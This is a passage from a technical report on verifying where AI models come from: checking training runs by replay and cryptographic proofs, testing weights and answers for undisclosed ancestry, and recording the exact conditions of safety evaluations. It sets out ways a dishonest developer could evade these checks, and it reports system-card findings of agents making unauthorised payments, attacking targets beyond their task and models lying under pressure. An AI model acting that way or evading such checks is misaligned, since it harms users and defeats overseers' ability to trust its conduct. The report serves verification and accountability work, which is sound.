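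Replaying one segment at a time keeps the differences small because each replay starts from a reported checkpoint. Choi and colleagues use a tolerance that earlier researchers had developed for proof-of-learning. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the reported checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and $\hat{W}_i$ is the verifier's own result, the error is

$$e_i = \frac{\|\hat{W}_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\|\hat{W}_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\right)}$$

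Here, $e_i$ is the distance between the two results, divided by the average distance that the weights moved during the segment. The verifier accepts the segment if $e_i$ is below a tolerance $\epsilon$. To choose $\epsilon$, the verifier can retrain an honest segment several times and set $\epsilon$ slightly above the variation in the results. The verifier will reject honest developers if $\epsilon$ is too low and accept forgeries if it is too high.

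Shorter segments leave less room for differences to build up, but they require more checkpoints. *OVIG* (2026) treats segment length as a trade-off between how detailed the check is and the resources needed for the evidence. For Marlow's model, one checkpoint with the optimiser's state takes up about 700 GB. Saving one every 50 steps of the second run would require about 10 TB, and every five steps about 105 TB.

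A tolerance also lets a dishonest developer alter the model gradually. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 1% and the developer shifts every reported checkpoint by slightly less than that, always in the same direction. Each replay starts from a checkpoint that already contains the earlier shifts, so it measures only the latest one. After 1,000 segments of equal length, the shifts could add up to almost as much movement as ten segments of training, unless training undid them. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this reason and require every bit to match.

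### Training that repeats exactly

Engineers can make training repeat exactly by forcing the software to add numbers in a fixed order. This is easiest if the verifier uses the same kind of chip and the same software as the developer. Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every bit matched. Their recording system, including the fixed order, made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% slower on 512-token texts and 50% slower on 2,048-token texts.

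Large developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as tracking down bugs. *DASH* (2026) describes it as increasingly standard in industry, although a fixed order of operations can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. *DASH* also introduces a schedule that makes one of the slowest parts up to 1.28 times as fast. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, the training software for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end. Training at that scale therefore already has the repeatability that exact replay needs, though an outside verifier would also need DeepSeek's data, checkpoints and type of hardware.

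Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model's own answers must also be the same each time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that two open-source projects, SGLang and slime, have achieved fully reproducible reinforcement learning. The changes that made the answers repeatable slowed SGLang's text generation by about 34%.

Donaghy and colleagues at the AI company Gensyn went further and made training repeat exactly on different kinds of hardware. They trained Open-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens using 48 H100s over about a month. They published the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Anyone can rerun part of the training on an NVIDIA GPU, an Apple GPU or an ordinary processor and should get exactly the same bits. The arithmetic comes from Gensyn's proprietary library, which makes every chip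 follow the same rules for adding and rounding.

This made training take about five times as long as with ordinary optimised software. Partly for that reason, Open-1B trained on a tenth as much text as the comparable OLMo 2 1B, and its average benchmark score was 25.4, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B. A company like Tern would probably not accept a fivefold increase in the cost of pretraining. Requiring matching hardware is more realistic for a large developer, but fewer outsiders can then do the checking.

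Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to verify individual steps until they have covered all 80,957. Together the volunteers would have to repeat the entire computation, but no one would have to do it all alone. Requiring an exact match removes the tolerance that a cheat could exploit, but it can't detect cheating in steps that nobody has checked.

### Recording a sketch of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines occasional replays with a quick check of every update. Its software projects the weights onto a fixed set of random directions and records a hash of the result, called a sketch. The sketch at the end of one update must match the sketch at the start of the next, so a developer can't quietly swap in different weights between the two. Liu and Sharma tried to change a 100-million-parameter model's behaviour without changing its sketch, but the sketch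 revealed every attempt.

The software also replays a random 1% of the updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, the whole system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It reliably detected undeclared data in tests where the method of Choi and colleagues often failed.

In those tests, however, Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through the run. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a developer who falsifies 300 updates has about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one who falsifies only ten has a 90% chance. The checking program also runs on the developer's machine. Liu and Sharma scrambled its code and assume that the developer can't alter or imitate it, which is a fairly weak basis for trust because a determined developer can study the program for as long as they like.

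### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Replaying a segment usually requires the verifier to see the developer's data and weights. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince the verifier that a calculation is correct without revealing the private values in it.

To prove one training step, the developer's software rewrites it as a very large set of equations whose unknowns are the data, the weights and all the intermediate results. The developer commits to a solution, much as one commits to a file by publishing its digest, then answers a few random questions about it. The mathematics spreads any error across the whole solution, so a false solution fails almost every possible question. The proof can cover every step of a run, with a negligible chance of missing even one false step.

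Proving training takes a lot of computation because each step includes a prediction, a gradient calculation and the optimiser's update. Xia and colleagues needed 424,014 equations to describe one step of a toy two-layer model that reads 32 tokens at a time, though their check showed the auditor all the values. Some functions in a language model are also hard to express as additions and multiplications, so the software approximates them with lookup tables.

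*zkDL* (2023) introduced what its designers call the first zero-knowledge proof for deep-learning training. Liu and Sharma report that the proof takes less than a second per update for a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system that also combines the proofs of many steps, needs about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Even at that speed, proving as many steps as Open-1B's training used would take more than two years on one machine.

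### Verifiable Fine-Tuning

Proving a fine-tuning run can be much cheaper if most of the model stays fixed. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a pair of small matrices beside each of the chosen weight matrices. The "rank" sets the size of these matrices. Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, designed a proof system around this method:

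1. The developer publishes digests of the starting model, the dataset and a list of rules that fixes the settings and the permitted data sources.
2. The software selects examples from the dataset. The selection can be public, or it can stay hidden while the developer proves that every example belongs to the dataset.
3. For each step, the developer proves that the gradient and the optimiser's update follow the rules.
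4. The software combines the proofs of all the steps into one.
5. The verifier checks this final proof against the published digests.

The result is a proof that the fine-tuned model came from that starting model, that dataset and those rules. It can also show that the run stayed within limits on particular kinds of data, such as a maximum share of medical texts. Akgül and colleagues report that proving each step took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for ranks 8 and 16 and texts of 2,048 tokens. The final proof was 4 to 6 MB, and checking it took less than 200 milliseconds. The approximations made the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

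Their summary doesn't give the size of the base model, so the results are hard to apply to Marlow. The times almost certainly wouldn't carry over to 70 billion parameters, but if they did, proving the 750 steps of Marlow's second run would take between 3.5 and 6.5 hours. Liang and colleagues needed 41 to 59 seconds to prove most of one prediction pass through models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model of 13 billion. Those figures are for texts of 512 tokens and don't include the gradient or the optimiser. Marlow's 48,000 pairs contain 96,000 answers, so even at 131 seconds each, proving the prediction passes alone would take one machine nearly five months.

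Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of a large model's training with current techniques. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic, and titled their June 2026 paper *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*. Published timings do not yet cover anything close to a pretraining run like Tern's.

Even a complete proof has limits. Akgül and colleagues' system also has a tolerance, since it allows a small rounding error in each update, but this tolerance applies to each number separately. The proof shows that the developer used the declared dataset, but somebody may have poisoned that dataset beforehand. The developer also has to reveal its training procedure, because the verifier needs to know which calculation the proof covers. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this procedure is often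 a trade secret.

Some "proofs of training" prove only the finished model's test score. In Liang and colleagues' system, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves the model's score on them. The computation required doesn't depend on how long the training took, because the proof doesn't cover the training. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) classifies such proofs separately from those that cover every training update. Marlow's approver should check which kind a supplier is offering, since a proven test score doesn't show where a model came from.

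### Cost, secrecy and trust

| Method | Cost | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the whole run | As much as the original training | All data, code and weights | Their own machines and software | Changes within the tolerance, if there is one |
| Committed data order and memory tests | About 1.3% of training | All data, code and checkpoints | That no forger has found a way around the tests | Undeclared extra data |
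| Replaying random segments | The share replayed, plus storage and any slowdown from a fixed order | The data and checkpoints for those segments | That the developer couldn't predict the choice | A few false segments |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | A certificate, and in open projects also the data | A scrambled program on the developer's machine | A few false updates |
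| Zero-knowledge proof of every step | Far more than training, for large models | The procedure, but not the data or weights | The cryptography and the translation into equations | Changes within the rounding allowance |

Protected hardware costs less than most of these methods and keeps the data private, but the verifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. As a compromise, Choi and colleagues suggest running replays on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The developer would give the verifier only digests, and the data and weights would never leave the cluster. If the verifier can't afford suitable hardware, the developer could rerun a chosen segment and save checkpoints more often. The verifier would then choose one of the shorter segments, and they would repeat this until one was short enough for the verifier to replay.

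Marlow can still arrange most of this for its own runs, at worst by training again with better records. For Tern's model, Marlow depends on the records Tern kept. If Tern has deleted its intermediate checkpoints, nobody can replay selected parts of the pretraining, and proving the run afterwards would require repeating all of it. Marlow could then only test the finished weights for signs of their ancestry, which doesn't require a transcript.

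## Testing a finished model for undisclosed ancestry

On 19 March 2026 the programming-software company Cursor launched a coding model called Composer 2. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, the launch post gave the model's price and test scores but did not name the model it was built on. VentureBeat reported that a developer known as Fynn found out within hours by passing Cursor's traffic through a program that displayed each request. One request contained the identifier `kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`, which pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A Cursor vice-president soon confirmed the connection, and co-founder Aman Sanger said leaving it out had been "a miss".

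In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor had access to Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a hosting company. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) later named the base model and said Cursor chose it partly for its scores on internal tests, such as how well it predicted Cursor's own code. Cursor also said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training.

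Fynn was lucky to find the identifier. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model and quickly did the same for Composer 2. An engineer could also have given the model a different name. Without the identifier, outsiders would have had to infer the model's ancestry from its answers, because Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service. When a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can compare those too, but a dispute in South Korea two months earlier had shown that such a comparison can go badly wrong.

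### The Solar Open dispute

The South Korean government required the five teams in its national AI model contest to train their own weights. One team, Upstage, entered a model called Solar Open 100B. On 1 January 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the startup Sionic AI ("Psionic AI" in some English reports), claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

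Ko's evidence came from the normalisation weights. Each layer of these models rescales the values passing through it to keep them in a workable range, then multiplies each one by a learned weight. Both models have 4,096 such weights at each of these steps. Ko compared them by cosine similarity, which treats two lists of numbers $a$ and $b$ as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction:

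$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means a right angle. The published figures differ. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported a similarity of 96.8% in certain sections. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which corrects the company's own claim, gives the original figure as 0.99. The new calculation gives values from 0.94 to 0.99 across the layers, with an average of 0.95.

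These numbers look damning, but unrelated models can easily produce them. Normalisation weights usually start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so the arrows point in roughly the same direction whatever the models have learned. Take two lists of four weights:

$$a = (0.9,\ 1.1,\ 0.9,\ 1.1), \qquad b = (0.9,\ 0.9,\ 1.1,\ 1.1)$$

Their cosine similarity is $4.00 / 4.04 \approx 0.99$. But knowing whether a weight in $a$ is above or below average doesn't help you predict the matching weight in $b$. Subtracting the average, which is 1 in both lists, leaves $(-0.1, 0.1, -0.1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, -0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. The cosine similarity of these new lists, called the Pearson correlation of $a$ and $b$, is 0.

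More generally, if two long lists have unrelated patterns and their entries typically vary by a fraction $c$ of the average, their cosine similarity is about $1/(1+c^2)$. This is 0.99 when $c$ is 10% and 0.95 when $c$ is 23%.

Sionic AI recalculated the similarities with the averages removed and added two comparisons that the original claim had lacked:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
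|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Disputed | 0.95 on average, 0.99 at most | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tune of GLM | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | About 0.99 | 0.02 |

Phi, a Microsoft model unconnected to the dispute, looks just as close to GLM as Solar does if the averages are not removed. Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar with every layer of GLM. The average cosine similarity was 0.95 for corresponding layers and 0.94 for non-corresponding layers. Copying would normally make corresponding layers noticeably more similar than the others.

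Sionic AI found that fine-tuning had changed up to 96% of the normalisation weights in INTELLECT-3's early layers, though only by tiny amounts. This ruled out the possibility that the developers had frozen these weights, in which case they would have matched the base model's automatically and INTELLECT-3 would have been a poor comparison.

A correlation of 0.01 removes the evidence for copying, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained the model from scratch. Sionic AI concludes that normalisation weights alone can't settle the question, since the ones it compared make up less than 0.0002% of the model. Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, put the share at 0.0004%, probably because he counted both normalisation steps in each layer. According to Digital Today, he argued that this showed that the other 99.9996% of Solar was completely different from other models, but showing that would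 require comparing those weights too.

### The training record and the Naver ruling

Kim had better evidence. On 2 January he showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with around 2,000 more watching online. These records can help show whether training started from random weights. A model with random weights assigns nearly equal probability to every token in its vocabulary, so with Solar's 196,000 tokens its loss should begin near $\ln(196{,}000) \approx 12.2$. A run that started from GLM's weights would begin much lower or, if Upstage had replaced the vocabulary, would probably improve much faster. A loss curve in a log is easy to fake, but a matching series of checkpoints is harder to forge. Neither news outlet reports that anyone replayed part of the training to check the records.

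Kim also pointed out that the two models shared only about 80,000 tokens, or 41% of Solar's vocabulary, while models from the same family usually share more than 70%. Those tokens make up about 53% of GLM's smaller vocabulary, so the percentage depends partly on which model's vocabulary is used as the denominator. A company can also replace the vocabulary of a model it has copied, so vocabulary overlap is weak evidence for or against copying.

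Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had wanted to raise the matter quickly, before further checks, because of the model's national importance.

A few days later another team, Naver Cloud, faced a similar accusation about its vision encoder, the component that converts images into a form the language model can use. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility* reported claims that the encoder's weights closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen in both cosine similarity and correlation. Solar had not matched GLM on correlation, so the evidence against Naver was much stronger.

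The science ministry eliminated Naver on 15 January without needing statistical evidence. Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) translates a question-and-answer session in which an official explained that Naver's own technical report said it had used an open model's weights unchanged for its video and audio encoders. The ministry accepted that developers often use outside encoders, but objected that Naver had kept the weights frozen although the contest required each team to initialise and train its own. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the borrowed part was small, but the evaluation had already ended.

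The ministry checked the other teams' technical reports and found that they met the requirement. Experts had criticised how Upstage credited its references, but considered this an ethical shortcoming rather than a technical reason to fail the model. Naver announced its own vision encoder in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (June 2026).

### Comparing weights with a proper baseline

Sionic AI's revised analysis had a baseline of only a few models. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found a way to generate a much larger baseline without training any new models. Their method relies on the fact that the hidden units inside each layer have no natural order. Swapping unit 5 with unit 900, along with all their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training from random weights is equally likely to produce either order, but a fine-tuned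 model inherits its parent's order.

The basic test has three steps:

1. Measure how similar the two models are, comparing unit 1 with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model $T$ times and measure the similarity after each shuffle.
3. Count the number of shuffles, $k$, that score at least as high as the original order.

The p-value is then

$$p = \frac{1+k}{T+1}$$

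If the two models started from independent random weights, the original order is no more special than any shuffle, so $p$ will be 0.01 or less only 1% of the time. This holds even if both developers used the same training data. With 99 shuffles, $p$ can't go below 0.01. To get smaller values without millions of shuffles, Zhu and colleagues match each unit in one model to its most similar unit in the other. They then test whether the matches follow the original order and combine the results from all the layers.

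Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same architecture, which made 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small for a computer's standard number format, which has a lower limit of around $10^{-308}$. One of these models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2 70B. It did not flag two models that they had trained in the same way on the same data but from different random weights.

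*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (Zhang and Goldstein, 2026) compares two models' embedding tables, which hold one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Consistently rotating a model's whole internal coordinate system doesn't change its answers, so training is unlikely to rotate it. A derived model should therefore keep its parent's coordinates, while two independent models should have unrelated ones.

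Zhang and Goldstein calculate the rotation $\tilde{U}$ that best lines up the two tables, using only the tokens that both models share. They then find the simple reordering of coordinates, $P$, that comes closest to this rotation. The agreement between them is $c = \mathrm{Tr}(P\tilde{U}^{\mathsf T})$, which can be at most $n$, the number of coordinates. The p-value is approximately

$$p \approx n!\; e^{-c^2/2}$$

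The factor $n!$ allows for the fact that they picked the best of $n!$ possible reorderings.

In one experiment, a small Qwen model was given a new tokenizer, stripped of its embedding table and trained on 12 billion tokens. The model has 896 coordinates, and $\ln(896!)$ is about 5,199. After 1.64 billion tokens, $c$ was 94.5 and $c^2/2$ was about 4,465, which is less than 5,199, so the test found nothing. By the end of training, $c$ had risen to 325.9 and $c^2/2$ to about 53,105, which gives a p-value of roughly $10^{-20{,}806}$. The new vocabulary hid the model's ancestry only until the new embeddings were properly trained.

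A number like that rules out coincidence, but not other innocent explanations, such as someone comparing the wrong file. Both tests also treat models as related if they started from the same random weights, even if nobody copied a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein confirmed this by training four small models from two random seeds on two datasets. Models matched when they shared a seed, but not when they shared only a dataset. Two companies that used the same software with the same default seed could in principle trigger a match.

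The tests also don't show which model came first. If Marlow and a competitor both fine-tuned Tern's base model, their products would match both each other and Tern's model. Zhang and Goldstein say their method can't yet work out such family trees. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) attempts part of this by distinguishing models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series. Dated evidence, such as an entry in a transparency log, is usually a simpler way to establish the order.

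Marlow could use a weight comparison even though nobody has accused it of anything. If Marlow lost the record of its first fine-tuning run, the test could still confirm that candidate 3 descends from Tern's model, although it wouldn't recover the list of datasets. Marlow could also compare Tern's weights with those of other open models of a similar design, to check whether Tern's model descends from one of them.

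### Testing through the answers alone

Without the weights, a tester has to compare how models behave, which is less reliable than comparing weights. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama's next-token predictions differ more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than some unrelated models' predictions do.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often unrelated models agree and uses that as a baseline. The test uses thousands of short random prompts, avoiding ones with an obvious continuation such as "To be or not to". It records how often the suspect model's first token matches the possible parent's, and how often it matches that of each control model known not to be an ancestor. It reports a parent only if the suspect agrees with it significantly more often than with every control, after correcting for the number of comparisons.

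The method was tested on more than 600 Hugging Face models with up to 4 billion parameters. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the parents it reported were real (precision), and it found 80% to 90% of all real parents (recall).

On the larger and more varied of two benchmarks, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. Suppose a suspect model agrees with a possible parent on 39% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 36%. The 3-point gap has a standard error of about 1.25 points, so it is statistically significant ($p \approx 0.008$). But it could easily arise because the two developers used similar training data. Using more prompts would make the estimate of the gap more precise, but it wouldn't show why the models agree.

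The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision on the varied benchmark fell below 10%. The controls should include models built for the same purpose as the model being tested, because a medical model, for example, will agree more with other medical models than with a general one.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes instead, as a teacher might when two students hand in the same wrong answers. For each possible parent, the software selects 40 multiple-choice questions from a pool of 3,000. On each question, the parent must give the same wrong answer with high confidence however the options are ordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. The tester then puts these questions to the suspect model, with the options in each of four orders, and counts how often it gives the parent's wrong answers.

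Zhang and colleagues tested 770 pairs of models from a set of 56 published models, and 98 of the pairs were related. With the threshold set to allow false matches in 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs. The method of Nikolić and colleagues detected 19.4% at the same threshold.

Much of this difference came from how the models received the questions. Many chat models receive each question inside a template, while a base model reads plain text, and the template changes the first token of the answer. When Zhang and colleagues gave every model plain text, the older method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than Stemma did, but Stemma still found the most related pairs at the 1% threshold. An outsider testing a commercial service usually can't remove the template, so the first comparison is probably more realistic.

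It is uncertain whether either method would have identified Composer 2 as a derivative of Kimi K2.5. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion. Cursor's own training also used three times as much computing power as the base model's training, whereas Nikolić and colleagues designed their test for lighter changes.

### Searching through many possible parents

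A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low if a tester already suspects one particular parent. It is much less reassuring if the tester has no suspect and compares the model with everything on a download site. With 600 unrelated candidates, the expected number of false matches is

$$600 \times 0.01 = 6$$

If the errors are independent, the chance of no false matches is $0.99^{600}$, or about 0.2%. If the pool also contains one real parent, and the test finds real parents 87.8% of the time, as Stemma did, the search will produce about seven matches on average. Only about one in eight of them will be real. Publishing only the strongest match, without mentioning the other candidates, makes it look like the result of a single test.

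The usual remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of candidates. Keeping the chance of any false match below 1% would require a p-value below about 0.000017 in each of the 600 comparisons. The weight tests meet this standard easily for ordinary fine-tunes. It's hard to tell whether black-box tests meet it, because Stemma's benchmark contained only 672 unrelated pairs, too few to measure an error rate of one in 60,000.

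*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests all the candidates together. Its method checks whether any candidate is closer to the suspect than would be expected if all were equally close. If so, it moves the closest one into a "provenance set" and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when none stands out. The method also suits models with several ancestors, such as a fine-tune of a fine-tune.

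In tests with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the method returned a set that contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. When the candidates did not include a parent, methods that test one pair at a time became less accurate as the pool grew, while this method's accuracy stayed fairly stable. Its benchmark covered 455 models with at most 3 billion parameters. The main experiments used 100,000 prompts per model, which could be expensive on a commercial API.

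Qiu and colleagues prove a guarantee against failing to detect ancestors, but it holds only for ancestors in the pool and only in the limit of a very large number of prompts. If the real parent is an unpublished model, the method may return one of its published relatives or nothing.

### Hiding a model's parent

A dishonest developer can defeat the basic test of Zhu and colleagues with almost no effort by shuffling the model's hidden units after fine-tuning. This removes their inherited order without changing how the model works. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) also lists further fine-tuning, pruning (removing parts of the network) and quantisation as ways to disguise a copied model while keeping most of its abilities.

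Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test that doesn't depend on the original order. In most current language models, two separate sets of weights feed each hidden unit, and shuffling one set without shuffling the other in the same way stops the model from working properly. The test matches the units of the two models twice, once with each set, and checks whether the matchings agree. It still detected the parent when Zhu and colleagues replaced any one of the 32 blocks containing these units with a newly trained one. It can also identify which layers of a large model someone used to make a smaller one. Unlike the first test, it doesn't produce exact p-values, but its results behaved like p-values on 141 unrelated pairs of models.

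Adding random noise to the weights does little to hide a model's ancestry. Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embedding weights to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about the level of random guessing, but its measured alignment with the original was still above 99%. They acknowledge that their method might not detect some combinations of other changes.

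Black-box tests are easier to evade because the developer controls every answer. Stemma takes its questions from MMLU, a public test, so a developer could train the model to answer those questions differently. A developer could also try to recognise the test prompts and send them to another model. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested their methods against someone trying to evade them. Private questions would make evasion harder, but they would also make the result harder for the accused company to check. Zhang and colleagues advise against basing an accusation on a Stemma score alone.

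### Training on another model's answers

A developer can distill a model (the "teacher") into a new one (the "student"), taking a great deal from the teacher without copying any of its weights. If the student started from its own random weights, the weight tests correctly classify it as independent of the teacher. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count distilled models as independent. The Korean contest's requirement, as the ministry described it, was also about who had trained the weights, so a model trained from scratch on GLM's answers might have passed.

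*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) states that it is quite difficult to determine whether a model had any teacher, but easier if the tester also has an earlier version of the same model. For each possible teacher, the method measures how much more strongly the newer version favours that teacher's answers than the older version did. This cancels out preferences the older version already had. If Tern had published an earlier version of its base model, Marlow could make this comparison, but the result would cover only the training between the two versions.

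Other methods work without an earlier version. *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs the student's weights but not the teacher's, and can choose the most likely teacher from a list. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares only texts from the student and the possible teachers, and aims to identify the teacher even after the student has had further training. Neither method can identify a teacher missing from its list of candidates.

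A teacher's owner can get stronger evidence by watermarking the teacher's text in advance. A text watermark slightly changes which words a model chooses, following a secret pattern that the owner can later test for. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) generated 40,000 passages from each of two watermarked models and fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each set. The owner's test flagged 79% of one student's texts and 81% of the other's. When the same teachers had no watermark, the test flagged 1.3% to 1.4% of their students' texts. If the errors in different texts are roughly independent, a few dozen texts would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of student with near certainty.

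The owner has to add the watermark before anyone collects the answers, so this can't help with models that are already in use. Marlow itself also can't run such a test on Tern's model, because only the teacher's owner knows the pattern.

Even a clear trace of a teacher doesn't show that the developer distilled it deliberately. People post chatbot answers on the web, and a company that trains on web pages will pick some up without querying the chatbot. The teacher may also have learned from a third model, in which case the student can resemble both. If Marlow found signs of another company's model in Tern's, it would still need Tern's data records to learn how they got there.

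## Matching safety evaluations to the model that was tested

Marlow's approver will rely heavily on the safety team's report, which still identifies the tested model only as "candidate 3". Adding the model's digest would show exactly which weights were tested. The score can still be misleading, because the same weights may score very differently with other instructions, filters, or grading methods.

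### What an evaluation record has to fix

To interpret a test result later, a reader needs to know the exact model, which safeguards were on, the prompts and tools, the version of the test, the grader, the raw outputs, and who ran the test and when. Developers' documents show how much each of these can matter.

Even a digest may not fully identify what the evaluators tested. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and is available only to a few trusted partners. If both use the same weight files, a record containing only the digest would match both configurations. Anthropic corrected figures that named the wrong configuration, and later clarified that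 some concerns in the card applied to an earlier version of the safeguards.

Safeguards include the refusal training inside the weights and the filters outside them. Developers test "helpful-only" versions, which do not refuse, to find out what a model could do without that training. In its 2025 system card for the o3 and o4-mini models, OpenAI reports that the helpful-only versions scored above 20% in every category of a test on creating biological threats. The versions it planned to launch refused every question about operational planning. The helpful-only scores are relevant if someone steals the weights or gets past the refusals, while the results for the planned launch versions describe what an ordinary user would get.

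*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should publish both kinds of result. The paper compares four models from 2024. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they tested knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% of these correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with about half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. A knowledge test alone would have made the two models look equally risky.

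Prompts can affect test results as much as safeguards do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where an agent might make an unauthorised payment or leak data. Without the instructions that tell the agent when to ask for approval, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, caused unwanted outcomes in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Astra's advantage shrank from more than fivefold to less than threefold. In another test, the UK's AI Security Institute checked whether Astra would attack simulated targets outside its assigned task. Astra did so in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out such access more explicitly.

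xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) leaves it unclear which prompt users got. The model gave dishonest answers 47% of the time in a test that pressures models to lie, and 21% of the time when xAI added a short instruction to be truthful. In one passage xAI says it implemented this kind of instruction in Grok 4 Fast. In another it says the deployed prompt contains no explicit instruction against deception. A digest of the deployed prompt, next to each score, would have shown which number applied.

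Small errors in describing a test are common. Anthropic had to change "OSWorld" to "OSWorld-Verified" throughout its card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the card for Opus 4.8, it replaced "a 1M token limit" with "an unlimited token budget", which is a large difference in a test where a model can keep trying. OpenAI had a similar problem with the target of a test. Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, but experts then found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release.

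The scoring rule can decide whether a model crosses a danger threshold. On 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63%, below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. Counting refusals as correct raised the score to 90%. OpenAI uses the higher figure as a cautious upper bound, since a refusal may hide knowledge. Either score is defensible, but readers need to know which rule produced it. Developers sometimes describe the rule incorrectly. Anthropic corrected the Mythos 5 and Fable 5 card because its description of one test included a grading change that the published runs had not yet used.

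If the evaluator keeps the raw outputs, someone can apply a different scoring rule later without running the model again. The outputs and settings can also help an investigator diagnose faults like the misconfiguration that led OpenAI to revise Astra's scores on a set of health tests nearly three weeks after publication. The investigator can tell whether the fault affected the model's answers, which would require a new run, or only the grades.

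### A record for candidate 3

Marlow's safety team could record all this in an in-toto statement like the one for the second fine-tuning run. The test consists of 400 harmful requests, each given to the model five times.

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
  "subject": [{
    "name": "candidate-3",
    "digest": {"sha256": "9f2c...41ab"}
  }],
  "predicateType": "Marlow evaluation record v1",
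  "predicate": {
    "modelAsRun": {"precision": "16-bit",
                   "servingSoftware": "sha256:4c70...a8d1"},
    "safeguards": {"refusalTraining": "on",
                   "inputFilter": "off", "outputFilter": "off"},
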